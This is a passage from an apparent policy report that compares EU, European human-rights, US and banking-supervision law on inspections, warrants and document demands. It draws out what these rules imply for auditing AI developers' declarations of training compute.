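Employees also write about work on their own phones, which also hold messages to their families and doctors. The General Court addressed this in June 2026 in two cases about written requests for documents, not raids. The French media group Vivendi had notified the Commission in October 2022 of its plan to take over its competitor Lagardère. The Commission approved the deal in June 2023 but suspected that Vivendi had taken control too early. In September 2023, the Commission ordered both companies to search their employees' communications and hand over the results.

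According to Mondaq's *Procedural themes in EU merger enforcement*, the request covered fifteen named people, including senior managers and journalists, and went back to March 2020. The companies had to apply about 100 search terms to emails, text messages, WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, and any deleted files they could recover. Vivendi expected to have to disclose tens of thousands of documents. Personal phones were included if their owners had used them for work even once.

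The companies argued that this violated the right to private life (cases T-1097/23 and T-1119/23). The General Court accepted that the interference could be serious but considered it justified, according to a press release on the judgments (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Competition*, 2026). The Commission had limited the search to certain people, a fixed period and precise terms. If a company could withhold messages just because they were on a private device, employees could evade an investigation by switching phones.

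The safeguards for sensitive material also counted in the Commission's favor. Slaughter and May's *General Court rules on European Commission's document gathering powers in merger investigations* mentions encryption and a virtual data room, a secure online space with restricted access. The companies could encrypt sensitive private documents and keep them separate from ordinary business ones. A small group could then examine them in the data room before anything went into the Commission's file. Vivendi (2026) announced that it would appeal to the Court of Justice.

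A compute audit should need much less private material, since scheduler logs and chip inventories contain little about anybody's private life. Inspectors would need private messages mostly to find out whether somebody had falsified a record on purpose, so they could reasonably leave phones alone until they found a discrepancy in the logs.

### Whether a lawsuit afterwards comes too late

Most of these protections work only after the Commission has read the data. Michelin waited more than 17 months between the raid and the judgment, Deutsche Bahn more than four years, and Les Mousquetaires about six. Suing does not stop an inspection. A company can ask for an urgent suspension, as Broadcom did, but unlike a raided company, Broadcom had received a written request and had time to go to court.

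An annulment can't make officials forget what they have read, either. The Commission may not cite Michelin's documents from the earlier period, but a document could still suggest whom to question or what to look for elsewhere. The Deutsche Bahn judgment offers some protection, because the court also annulled the inspections that resulted from the unlawful search. That connection was easy to see, but it would be much harder to prove that an official had asked a particular question because of an excluded email.

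The Commission replies that a company with advance warning can destroy evidence. This risk is real, since employees at Nexans and IFF deleted files even with inspectors already in the building. It justifies keeping the raid secret from the company, but not from a judge, who could examine the Commission's evidence and approve the raid in secret.

Deutsche Bahn argued that a judge should have approved the inspections beforehand, but lost on that point, according to Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice rules in Deutsche Bahn* (2015). The EU courts hold that a full court review after the inspection makes up for the lack of a warrant. The judges check whether the Commission had enough evidence when it ordered the raid, so the Commission can't use what it found to justify a weak suspicion.

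Michelin's case suggests that court review after a raid can also be more thorough than approval in advance. Michelin did not learn how the Commission had chosen it until the Commission filed its defense, and the court then gave the company two opportunities to comment. The gap in the evidence for the earlier period came to light because Michelin pressed the point and the judges asked about it. A judge approving the raid in secret would have heard only the Commission's side and could easily have missed the gap.

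That is a good reason to keep the later review, but it does little to rule out adding an earlier check. Officials could also copy the data and keep it sealed until a court ruled, which would prevent it from being destroyed or read too early. This would suit scheduler logs quite well, since they don't deteriorate while sealed. However, officials would have to wait to read the data, and if the ruling took 17 months, the developer might have released and replaced the model by then.

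### What prior suspicion would mean for compute audits

The hypothetical developer with the 30-day training run would be safe from a Commission-style raid at first, because nothing in its declaration looks suspicious. The authority would need a sign from another source, such as a whistleblower, unusual electricity use or a manager who mentions the month-long run at a conference.

Under the Michelin standard, the developer's boast might be enough to justify an inspection, particularly alongside electricity data. The developer could reply that the run had included long interruptions, but a plausible innocent explanation does not prevent an inspection. An authority could also use software to search developers' public statements, as the Commission did with earnings calls, and have officials read the statements it flagged. The authority therefore does not need very much evidence, but a discreet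 developer may not leave any.

The limits on an inspection's scope would be a bigger problem. Evidence about one training run would not automatically justify a search for others, and evidence about this year's models might not justify a search covering last year's. But inspectors looking for omitted runs have to search clusters that nobody has mentioned. The rule against fishing expeditions could prohibit much of that search unless the authority had reason to suspect that the developer was hiding clusters in general.

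A suspicion requirement also prevents inspectors from checking a declaration that shows no sign of being false. They could refute some false figures, but they would rarely confirm true ones or catch a developer who hides false ones well. An authority that wants to verify every declaration, or a random sample, needs the power to inspect without suspicion.

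## When European human rights law requires a judge's approval first

Inspectors in Europe must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, including the UK and every EU member. Article 8 gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Companies and individuals who get no remedy from their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

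The EU has not joined the Convention, so a company can't bring a case against the Commission before the European Court of Human Rights. But Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a matching right, which the Court of Justice interprets in line with the European Court of Human Rights' case law.

The rules on when inspectors need a judge's approval come from the court's decisions about particular searches. Article 8 itself does not mention judges or warrants. It allows officials to interfere with the right if they act "in accordance with the law" and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime or protecting the economy.

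### How business premises came under Article 8

The English text of Article 8 uses the word "home", which would not normally include an office, but the French text uses the broader word "domicile". The Strasbourg court relied partly on this difference in Niemietz v Germany (1992), when it held that a search of a lawyer's office had violated Article 8. It also reasoned that people can't always separate their work from their private lives.

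Société Colas Est v France (2002) extended the protection to companies. In November 1985, French officials raided 56 companies on the same day in an investigation of public works contractors, and took several thousand documents. French law at the time let them do this without a judge's approval. The court held that Article 8 could cover a company's registered office, branches and other business premises. It accepted that a state might have more freedom to inspect a company than a private home, but found that the French officials had too much power without a warrant, because they alone decided how many inspections to make, how long they should last and how far they should go.

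The next case left open whether a court could later remedy an inspection that no judge had approved. In November 2003, without a judge's approval, the Czech competition authority inspected the bakery company Delta Pekárny, which it suspected of coordinating prices with competitors. The company refused to let the inspectors examine some of its correspondence, and the authority fined it for failing to cooperate.

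Delta Pekárny could challenge the fine in the Czech courts, but they did not properly examine whether the inspection was necessary or went too far. The Strasbourg court found a violation in 2014. The lack of a warrant would not have been a violation by itself, because an effective review afterwards could have made up for it. Czech legislators then changed the law so that a company can challenge a raid in a separate court action, without waiting for the final infringement decision (Schoenherr's *Privacy at risk in Czech dawn raids* (2026)).

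In Vinci Construction v France (2015), by contrast, the officials had a judge's approval. They raided two construction companies in 2007 and copied entire email accounts, including messages to and from lawyers. The companies asked a French judge to cancel the seizures. The judge accepted that the copied data included lawyers' correspondence but checked only whether the officials had followed the correct procedure, without examining the documents.

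The Strasbourg court again found a violation. When a company explains why particular documents are privileged or irrelevant, the reviewing judge must examine those documents and, where appropriate, order their return. A warrant is therefore not enough if nobody can later correct how officials used it. Arthur Cox's *New CJEU guidance on dawn raid powers and seizure of business emails* (2026) mentions a similar Irish Supreme Court case, CRH v CCPC, which set out safeguards for seized material that falls outside an investigation.

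The test in these cases is fairly flexible. The court considers whether a judge approved the search, whether the officials had a reasonable suspicion and whether they limited what they were looking for. If there was no warrant, the law must restrict the officials' powers narrowly enough, and the company must be able to get a full and timely court review. Merely telling inspectors to behave reasonably doesn't make up for the lack of a warrant.

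### The Italian tax inspections

Tax officials often check returns that may be correct, much as a routine compute audit would check developers' declarations. The leading recent case on tax inspections is the European Court of Human Rights' *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025).

The case combined 13 applications from ten businesses, three of which complained about two inspections each. Most of the businesses were in or near Foggia, in southern Italy. Between 2018 and 2022, officials of the Tax Authority or the Revenue Police, a financial police force, visited them to check whether they had paid the right tax.

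The local head of one of the two services had authorized each visit. Some authorizations gave reasons, such as a low declared income or several years without an audit. One company had declared an income of €502 and losses of €82,821. Four gave little explanation beyond the Revenue Police's own initiative.

The officials asked for accounts, company books, invoices and any other relevant documents, including off-the-books records. They copied the data on one company's server. They seized documents from an accounting firm and took them to the police station. In another case they stored copied documents in a cabinet on the premises and put the owner's daughter, who worked there, in charge of them. They warned her that she would be criminally responsible if the documents were altered or removed. One inspection involved visits on 18 dates over about two months.

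The Tax Authority had not forced its way in, and the businesses had all cooperated. But a business that refused to produce documents risked a fine of €1,000 to €8,000 and could not use those documents in its own defense later. The Tax Authority could also estimate the business's income from other information. The court considered this enough pressure to count as an interference with the businesses' rights, although a less serious one than a criminal search.

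### Why the Italian law failed

The Strasbourg court applies its test less strictly to tax audits, as it did earlier in a Norwegian case about a shared server. Taxpayers have a duty to report accurately, and audits check whether they have. The judges accepted that efficiency might justify inspecting without a judge's approval first. They also accepted that officials might need to look beyond the official accounts, since a company that hides income is unlikely to record it there.

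Italy still lost, because its law gave officials what the European Court of Human Rights called "unfettered discretion". Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, had held that an authorization to enter business premises was a mere procedural step and did not need to contain reasons. The Revenue Police did not need a written authorization. Once inside, officials could collect evidence of any tax violation, even one unrelated to the reason for the visit.

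The Italian government pointed to guidelines for choosing whom to inspect, based on the size and type of business and an analysis of risk. The court was prepared to accept that such criteria might be enough if they bound officials. But under Italian law, an inspection remained lawful even if officials had ignored the guidelines. The court also noted that nobody could check how officials applied the criteria without public information about which premises they did and did not inspect.

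This suggests that an authority auditing compute could inspect developers it did not suspect, provided that binding rules determined whom it chose. The rules might consider the size of a developer's cluster, how close its declared figure was to 10^25 FLOP and how long ago it was last inspected. A published lottery might also work, since it would leave officials little room to target a company they disliked, but the court has not approved one. An authorization whose only stated purpose was "to check compliance with the AI rules" would have the same weakness as the Italian ones.

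The government also argued that businesses could go to court afterwards. The judges went through the available remedies and found none of them adequate:

| Remedy | Why it was inadequate |
|---|---|
| Tax courts | A business had to wait for a tax assessment, possibly for years, and a defective authorization did not invalidate the assessment |
| Civil courts | The government could not show that anyone had used this remedy successfully in a similar case, and without conditions for an inspection there was little for a judge to review |
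| Taxpayer's Guarantor | This official could make recommendations but not binding decisions |

The lack of reasons therefore weakened the protection by letting officials inspect as they liked and leaving any later judge without a standard to compare the inspection with.

### What Italy has to change

The court awarded each applicant only €3,200, but it described the problem as systemic and indicated what Italy's rules should contain. The rules should define when officials may enter business premises and require officials to justify each entry under those conditions. They should also prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials from keeping and using unrelated material. Officials must explain the reasons for an unannounced visit and its scope by the time it begins.

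A business must also be able to get a court review without waiting for a tax assessment. If it believes the officials are breaking the law, it should be able to get a quick, binding decision before the audit ends, not only sue afterwards. While inspectors are still at the data center, for example, a developer could ask a judge whether they may copy a model's weights, early enough for the ruling to prevent the copying.

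In the summer of 2025, Italy amended its law on taxpayers' rights to require that authorizations and inspection records state the circumstances and conditions that justified the visit. Critics considered the change too limited, with good reason, given the judgment. Written reasons make an inspection easier to review, but they do not create the quick review the court asked for or stop officials from keeping unrelated documents.

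The court decided *Agrisud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Others v. Italy* on 11 December 2025 (University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *European Court of Human Rights*), and its judgment was consistent with Italgomme. CBA's *The Agrisud judgment and the future of tax inspection powers in Italy* (2026) says the judgment shows the need for stricter authorization requirements and effective judicial oversight.

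The European Court of Human Rights' *Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (2026), a separate case with a confusingly similar name, followed on 5 March. Edilsud had its registered office at its owner's home. In February 2018, officers searched two cars and the entire house, including the bedrooms and bathrooms. They found nothing in the house, but one car contained documents about a client.

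A public prosecutor, rather than the head of the Revenue Police, had approved the search of Edilsud's office, which was in its owner's house. Italian law would have required the prosecutor to give reasons for searching a purely private home, but not one that was also business premises. The owner had therefore lost some protection by registering a company at his address. The court found another violation and noted that the government had not pointed to any new law or decisions that would make the remedies effective.

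### Company emails and private phones

The Italian cases and Vinci both concerned records that the authorities could plausibly regard as the company's own. The Court of Justice has been stricter about phones, which can contain much more about their owners than about the company.

The CJEU set out the principle in October 2024 in Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck (C-548/21). Austrian police had seized the phone of a man who was due to receive a parcel containing 85 grams of cannabis, and had tried and failed to unlock it. SCL's *CJEU considers police access to data in a mobile telephone* (2024) reports that the police had no authorization from a court or prosecutor, did not document the attempts and did not tell the owner. He found out when he challenged the seizure in court.

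The Court of Justice held that police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority to access personal data on mobile phones, but it did not limit such access to serious crimes. Agence Europe's *Police access to personal data on mobile phones* mentions an exception to prior approval for duly justified emergencies.

Landeck concerned a criminal investigation, but it raised an awkward question for competition authorities, which routinely copy personal data in employees' emails. The Court of Justice was already considering a Portuguese case about such emails. In an exceptional step, it reopened the hearing and referred the case to its Grand Chamber, which decides particularly important cases (VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025)).

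The Portuguese case, Imagens Médicas Integradas (C-258/23 to C-260/23), arose from three competition authority investigations into suspected price coordination for the remote reading of hospital scans, price fixing for Covid-19 tests and abuse of a dominant position in payment processing. The authority raided the companies with approval from the Public Prosecutor's Office. According to Mondaq, the inspectors examined work email accounts and seized thousands of computer files. The companies argued that only a judge could have authorized this.

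On 16 July 2026, the Grand Chamber agreed with the companies that work emails count as private communications even when they are purely about business, so seizing them interferes with a Charter right. But it held that an authority may seize emails relevant to its investigation without a judge's prior approval (CJEU, *Inspections by a competition authority*, 2026).

The court's main reason was that no less intrusive method would expose secret agreements as effectively. It also considered that the inspectors had limited access to the emails and could use the data only to identify the conduct under investigation. National law must still strictly limit the seizure and provide for full review by a court afterwards. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) adds that the review must offer appropriate redress and let a court decide whether the evidence is admissible.

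The prosecutor's approval was not a substitute for a judge's, but it counted in Portugal's favor because the court treated the prosecutor as an independent judicial authority that could help control the duration and scope of the raids. In Edilsud, the court gave the prosecutor's approval little weight because Italian law did not require reasons for it. Without that requirement, even an independent official can sign whatever the inspectors submit, which adds very little protection.

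The Grand Chamber then made an exception for phones, computers and other storage devices used for both work and private purposes. The data on such a device can reveal a great deal about its owner's life. If access would seriously interfere with the owner's privacy, the authority needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative body. This extends the Landeck rule to an investigation in which the most serious outcome may be a fine for the employer.

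The rule is less clear for devices the employer owns. The court's summary refers to devices "belonging to the managers and employees". Schoenherr argues that the same protection should cover company devices that staff may use privately, because the private data on them is what matters. This seems the better reading of the court's reasoning, but many employers allow some private use, so inspectors might need prior approval for most of the laptops in the building.

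Schoenherr also argues that an authority cannot act as the independent body for its own inspection, and that companies may now be able to challenge evidence from earlier raids. An authority that wants to read engineers' phones should therefore get outside approval before the raid, or secure the phones and get approval before anyone opens them. The second option would need its own legal basis, since taking a person's phone for several days is a considerable burden even if nobody reads it.

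The judgment concerned national competition authorities. The Charter also binds the Commission, so the same argument could apply to the phones its officials examine in a raid. The Grand Chamber did not have to decide that.

### Conditions set in advance in Britain

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enter business premises without a warrant in some circumstances, but it needs one to force its way in and search. It always needs a warrant to search a home. It can apply for a warrant to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, which has attached conditions to a warrant before the search, such as deadlines for returning phones.

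Setting conditions before an inspection has an advantage over reviewing it afterwards. An employee whose phone the CMA takes does not have to sue to get it back in a reasonable time, and the officials know the deadline for returning it before they decide how much to copy. A judge approving a compute audit could likewise set conditions, such as requiring inspectors to copy the scheduler log without disconnecting the cluster, or forbidding them to remove any model weights.

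In 2023 the British tribunal refused to let the CMA search homes in an investigation of construction chemical suppliers, because it wanted more specific evidence that people there would destroy or hide documents. The High Court ruled in 2024 that the tribunal had been too strict. People in a secret cartel may well hide evidence, and an authority can seldom prove in advance that they will.

### Servers, laptops and homes

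The rules differ mainly according to how much of a person's private life the inspectors are likely to see:

| What inspectors want to search | Is prior approval necessary? |
|---|---|
| Company servers and work email accounts | No, if the law limits the search and allows a full, prompt court review |
| Devices used only for work | No, under the same conditions |
| Employees' own phones and laptops, also used for work | Yes, from a court or an independent body, where access would seriously interfere with private life |
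| Company laptops and phones that staff may use privately | Unsettled, but probably yes |
| Homes | Yes under EU competition law (from a judge) and for the CMA (by warrant) |

The Strasbourg court does not require a judge to approve every search of a home, but it gives states less freedom to search homes than business premises. An authority would be unwise to enter an engineer's home without a judge's approval, and Edilsud suggests that it should not treat a home as an office merely because a company is registered there.

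For the hypothetical developer that halved the length of its training run, most of the useful evidence is on company systems. Inspectors could copy the scheduler log, utilization data and purchase records without a judge's prior approval if the law met the other conditions. They would probably need that approval to read an engineer's private messages about falsifying the log.

An engineer's laptop is a harder case if it contains the only copy of a configuration file or log. The file may reveal nothing about the engineer, but inspectors can't retrieve it without access to a device that also holds family photos. Prior approval limited to named folders or file types would solve most of this problem. A developer could avoid it entirely by keeping its training records on a company server, and an authority could reasonably require that.

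## United States antitrust: subpoenas and warrants instead of dawn raids

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, do not carry out dawn raids. In civil cases, they order companies in writing to produce the evidence they want. Officials arrive unannounced only in criminal cases, when Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents search a company with a judge's warrant.

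Congress could still authorize unannounced inspections of data centers, but the Constitution would limit them. The Supreme Court has worked out most of the limits in cases about warehouses, workplaces, junkyards and motels.

### Civil investigative demands

The Justice Department's main civil tool is the civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions, testify, or any combination of these. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, the Attorney General or the head of the department's Antitrust Division can issue one without a judge's approval. They need only "reason to believe" that someone may have material relevant to a civil antitrust investigation.

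When Congress created these demands in 1962, they covered only documents held by those under investigation. Since 1976, the government has been able to send them to anyone who may have relevant information. Under a similar law on training compute, an authority could send one demand to the developer and another to its cloud provider, which has less reason to lie.

The demand must state the suspected violation, describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to collect them. Officials then inspect and copy the documents at the company's main place of business, unless both sides agree on another place. This is a kind of on-site inspection, but the company selects the documents that officials see, and someone who knows the facts must swear that none are missing.

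US investigators can require an engineer to testify under oath, whereas the engineer can decline an interview with the Commission. The engineer may bring a lawyer, but the investigators must exclude nearly everyone else, including the engineer's manager. If the engineer refuses to answer on grounds of self-incrimination, the government can compel an answer by promising not to use it against the engineer. This could suit an authority that cares more about getting the true figure than about prosecuting the person who entered a false one.

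The investigators can't themselves punish a witness who refuses to answer and have to ask a federal district court for an order. Department lawyers may also show a grand jury what they receive, so a civil demand can supply evidence for a criminal case.

### The FTC's powers and the tobacco letters

The FTC can issue subpoenas (orders to produce documents or testify) and civil investigative demands. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to answer specific questions under oath in special reports.

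A company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel a demand. If the FTC denies the petition and the company still doesn't comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. This happened with Leader Automotive Group, a group of car dealerships, and a handout by Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) includes documents from both stages. The FTC also had to ask a court to make Stephen Bannon, a former White House strategist, comply with a demand (Federal Trade Commission, 2020).

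Section 9 of the FTC Act looks much more like an inspection power. It gives the FTC access "at all reasonable times" to the documentary evidence of any corporation it is investigating, and the right to copy it. In the early 1920s, the FTC tried to use section 9 against two tobacco companies. It demanded every letter and telegram that American Tobacco had exchanged with its wholesale customers in 1921. It demanded the same from P. Lorillard, along with the company's correspondence with salesmen and trade associations.

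In FTC v. American Tobacco (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the FTC look through everything "in the hope that something will turn up." Justice Holmes wrote that the law gave access to documentary evidence, not to all documents, and that the FTC had to offer some reason to think the papers it wanted were relevant.

Holmes wrote that the Court would need the most explicit language before it believed that Congress had meant to authorize such a search, and he left open whether Congress could do so. A compute law that granted only "access to records" would therefore risk the same narrow reading, and its drafters would do better to name the records they mean, such as scheduler logs, purchase records and electricity accounts.

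### The Morton Salt test for written demands

The U.S. Supreme Court was much more generous to the FTC in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered Morton Salt and other companies to stop certain trade practices, and later used section 6 to demand special reports on whether they were still complying. The companies objected that the demand was an unreasonable search.

The Court upheld the demand. It held that an agency may look into a possible violation without first accusing anyone, because agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that companies obey the law. A demand for information is valid if it meets three conditions:

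- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant

Four years earlier, in Oklahoma Press, a case about a newspaper publisher's wage records, the U.S. Supreme Court had compared an agency's investigation to a grand jury's. Both kinds of investigators may look for violations they can't yet prove, as long as they do not act arbitrarily or exceed their legal authority.

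Under Morton Salt, an agency with authority over training compute could probably require every large developer to submit its scheduler logs once a year. It would not need the sufficiently serious indicia that the Commission needs for a dawn raid. But the hypothetical developer that reported 14.3 days instead of 30 could edit its logs before sending them.

### Grand juries and FBI searches

Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and managers can go to prison for it. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, can use subpoenas to order witnesses to testify and companies to produce documents. Prosecutors issue these subpoenas in its name. A company can ask the court to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, it risks being held in contempt.

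To conduct a search, the FBI needs a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The company learns of the warrant when the agents arrive, and the agents can take originals. The company can later ask a court to return the property or exclude the evidence, but it can't stop the search by filing an objection.

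In February 2010, FBI agents searched the US subsidiary of Tokai Rika, a Japanese maker of car parts. When the company learned of the search, an executive told employees to delete data and destroy paper documents that probably contained evidence. In 2012 Tokai Rika agreed to plead guilty to fixing the prices of heater control panels and obstructing justice, and to pay $17.7 million.

The search therefore surprised only the subsidiary, and the rest of the company had warning. An AI developer with clusters in several places could react the same way unless agents reached every site at once or secured the remote accounts first.

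| Tool | Who issues it | What it reaches | When a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand (Justice Department) | The Attorney General or the head of the Antitrust Division | Documents, written answers and testimony | Before complying |
| Section 6(b) order | The FTC | Special reports and answers under oath | Before complying |
| Section 9 access | The FTC | Relevant documents of a company under investigation | Before complying |
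| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors, in the grand jury's name | Documents and testimony | Before complying |
| Criminal search warrant | A judge | The places and items named in the warrant | After the search |

A company can gain a lot of time by objecting before it complies. The tobacco companies' case ended more than two years after the Senate resolution that prompted the FTC's investigation. Few disputes reach the Supreme Court, but even a few months' delay could help a developer.

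A criminal search avoids the delay but would be hard to use to check compute figures. Knowingly giving a federal agency a false figure can be a crime, but prosecutors would need probable cause to believe the figure was false. The invented declaration doesn't provide it, because its two calculations agree.

### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In See v. Seattle (1967), the Supreme Court applied it to routine inspections of businesses. The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to admit a fire inspector who had no warrant, and the Court held that Seattle could not punish him for it.

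The leading U.S. case on surprise inspections is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and, since the inspector had none, refused to let him into the work area.

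OSHA got a court order three months later, but Barlow turned the inspector away again and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him in May 1978, by five votes to three, holding that the law violated the Fourth Amendment by authorizing inspections without a warrant. OSHA (1980) noted the Court's objection to the "almost unbridled discretion" that the law had given officials. The European Court of Human Rights objected to the Italian tax inspections on very similar grounds.

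The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get, however. A judge can issue an administrative warrant if the agency shows that it chose the business under reasonable standards set by law or by the agency itself. The agency does not have to show that the business has probably broken the rules. For a compute authority, a neutral plan to inspect each developer near the threshold every two years would probably be enough.

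The government had argued that a business could hide violations while the inspector went to get a warrant. The Court replied that a judge could issue the warrant *ex parte*, without notifying the business or hearing its side, and the inspector could then return unannounced. The Court also expected most businesses to let inspectors in voluntarily, so it did not expect many warrants to be needed.

### Junkyards and motels

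The U.S. Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it applied the exception to a Brooklyn junkyard. Five plainclothes police officers had arrived there in November 1982 and asked Joseph Burger for his license and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts, checked them on a police computer and found that some were stolen.

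New York law allowed this inspection without a warrant, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if the government has a substantial interest in the rules, if inspecting without a warrant is necessary to enforce them, and if the law limits officials' discretion enough to replace a warrant. The inspection was lawful even though police officers carried it out and found evidence of a separate crime.

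The U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to the police on demand. An operator who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to hand over the records, because an operator could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before risking the penalty.

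The Court called this opportunity "precompliance review". The police could issue a simple administrative subpoena without probable cause, and a hearing before a judge would be needed only if the hotel objected. If an officer had reason to fear that the hotel would alter the register, the officer could guard it until the hearing.

The dissenters thought the ordinance was reasonable as it stood. Justice Scalia pointed out that it let police examine only the register, not enter a motel's private areas. He also doubted that warrants and guards were workable for the roughly 2,000 hotels in Los Angeles. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* calls the decision important for government inspections generally and reads it as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

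### A hypothetical data center law

Suppose Congress passed a law allowing officials to enter any data center used to train AI models, at any time and without a warrant, and copy any record. Refusal would be a crime.

A developer could challenge the law itself, as the motel operators did in Patel, without disputing any particular inspection. Unless a court considered AI training a closely regulated industry, the developer would probably win, because the law provides for neither a warrant nor precompliance review and lets officials choose whom to inspect, when, and which records to read.

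The government could reasonably argue from Burger that AI training can qualify despite being new. New York's rules for junkyards that dismantled cars were also fairly recent. The Court accepted them partly because widespread car use was itself too recent for the trade to have an ancient history of supervision.

The government could also argue that training the largest models is dangerous. In Patel, the Court contrasted hotels with industries that pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", such as mining and firearms dealing. Few companies train models on this scale, and those that do choose to. The Court has reasoned that someone who enters a heavily regulated trade accepts its burdens along with its benefits.

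The developer would reply that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Junkyards were also closely related to the much older secondhand trade, which New York had supervised for many years. AI training grew out of software and cloud computing, which have no similar tradition of on-site government inspection.

The developer could also compare its chips to hotel rooms. The Court noted in Patel that almost any business premises can be used for a bad purpose, and that hotels are not dangerous in themselves. Most data centers likewise do ordinary work. This argument is weaker for a cluster that trains only very large models, but the hypothetical law covers every data center used for any AI training.

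The developer has the better case now, and the new law would do little to change that. In Patel the Court said Los Angeles had been wise not to claim that its inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Years of licensing, detailed safety rules and regular inspections would give the government a much better argument.

Even then, the law would have to pass Burger's three tests. The government's interest in preventing serious harm from AI would probably count as substantial. Necessity would be harder to show, because the Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that hotels with advance warning would falsify their registers. The government could answer that an officer can guard a paper register at a reception desk, while an administrator can edit a scheduler log from another country. But this is mainly a reason to secure the log quickly, which a warrant obtained in advance would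 allow.

As written, the law would also fail the third test. Congress could improve it by limiting inspections to training records and setting a schedule. For example, the Court has upheld a law that required mine inspections at least four times a year.

A state that relied on the exception for closely regulated industries might also have a problem under its own constitution. In People v. Scott (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow the U.S. Supreme Court on such industries under the state's constitution.

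### A warrant that the developer doesn't know about

Congress could require an administrative warrant and allow judges to issue it without notice to the developer, which would avoid the question of whether AI training is closely regulated. In Patel, the Court expressly approved surprise inspections with such a warrant.

The authority would first publish its criteria for choosing developers. An official would then show a judge that a developer met the criteria and ask for a warrant covering named sites and records, such as the scheduler logs and chip inventory for one year. The inspectors would arrive with the warrant and copy the logs before anyone had time to edit them. A developer that refused to let them in would be defying a court.

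The law should state that inspectors may get a warrant before their first visit. Otherwise a developer could argue that inspectors must first ask for permission, which would warn it of the inspection. A steel company raised a similar objection in *Marshall v. Huffhines Steel Co.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. It claimed that OSHA had no authority to get a warrant without notifying it, and the dispute depended on the wording of OSHA's regulations.

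This procedure would also be manageable. Justice Scalia worried about 2,000 hotels in one city, but only a small number of companies train models near 10^25 FLOP, so judges could handle a yearly application for each.

As with any secret approval, the judge would hear only the authority's side. The judge can check fairly easily whether a developer meets a published criterion, but may not know that copying a certain storage system would interrupt a training run. Sealing the copied logs for a few days while the developer raised its objections would resemble guarding the hotel register, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on doing this with computing clusters.

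### Obstruction law as a substitute for surprise

US agencies can rely on written demands partly because destroying evidence is a serious crime. A company must preserve relevant records once it receives a demand, and often earlier, when it can reasonably expect an investigation or lawsuit.

Congress dealt with the problem when it created the Justice Department's civil investigative demands. The U.S. Senate (1961) set out an offense for willfully hiding, destroying, altering or falsifying documents covered by a demand in order to avoid complying with it. The offense is now in section 1505 of the federal criminal code and carries up to five years in prison. Section 1519, which dates from 2002, covers anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, and carries up to 20 years.

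These penalties apply to individuals as well as companies, and can include prison. The European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances because an employee deleted messages, but it can't imprison anyone. In the US, an engineer whose manager asks them to alter the scheduler log to make a training run look shorter has a strong personal reason to refuse and to keep a copy of the request.

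However, the threat deters people only if they think they might be caught. Tokai Rika's executive ordered the destruction of evidence when the FBI was already at the subsidiary. A false entry in a log that nobody compares with other records could easily go unnoticed, and prosecutors must also prove intent. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after a month, long before any investigation, may not have committed a crime.

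Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to keep training logs for several years. Officials could then penalize a developer for a missing log without proving why the developer deleted it. In Patel, the Supreme Court struck down only the hotels' duty to hand over guest records on demand and left in place their duty to keep them.

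## Bank examinations in the euro area and the United States

Competition authorities raid companies they suspect of wrongdoing, but bank supervisors can examine a bank without any suspicion. A bank needs a license to take deposits, and by taking the license it accepts that officials will examine it for as long as it stays in business. The limits on dawn raids would probably protect the hypothetical developer, because its declaration looks normal, but examiners would still visit a bank whose figures looked just as normal.

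Banks also report a risk figure that resembles a training compute figure. A bank must have enough capital, broadly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and it needs more if its loans are riskier. Many large banks measure this risk with their own models. A bank that underestimates the risk can lend more or pay its shareholders more, so it has a reason to report a low figure.

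### The European Central Bank's powers

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's most significant banks directly since November 2014. These are mainly banks with more than €30 billion in assets, and national authorities look after the smaller ones from day to day. The ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1* contains the two regulations that govern its inspections. Under Articles 10 to 13 of Regulation 1024/2013, the ECB may:

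- demand any information it needs for supervision, including regular reports in a fixed format
- examine and copy a bank's books and records
- obtain written or oral explanations from the bank and its staff
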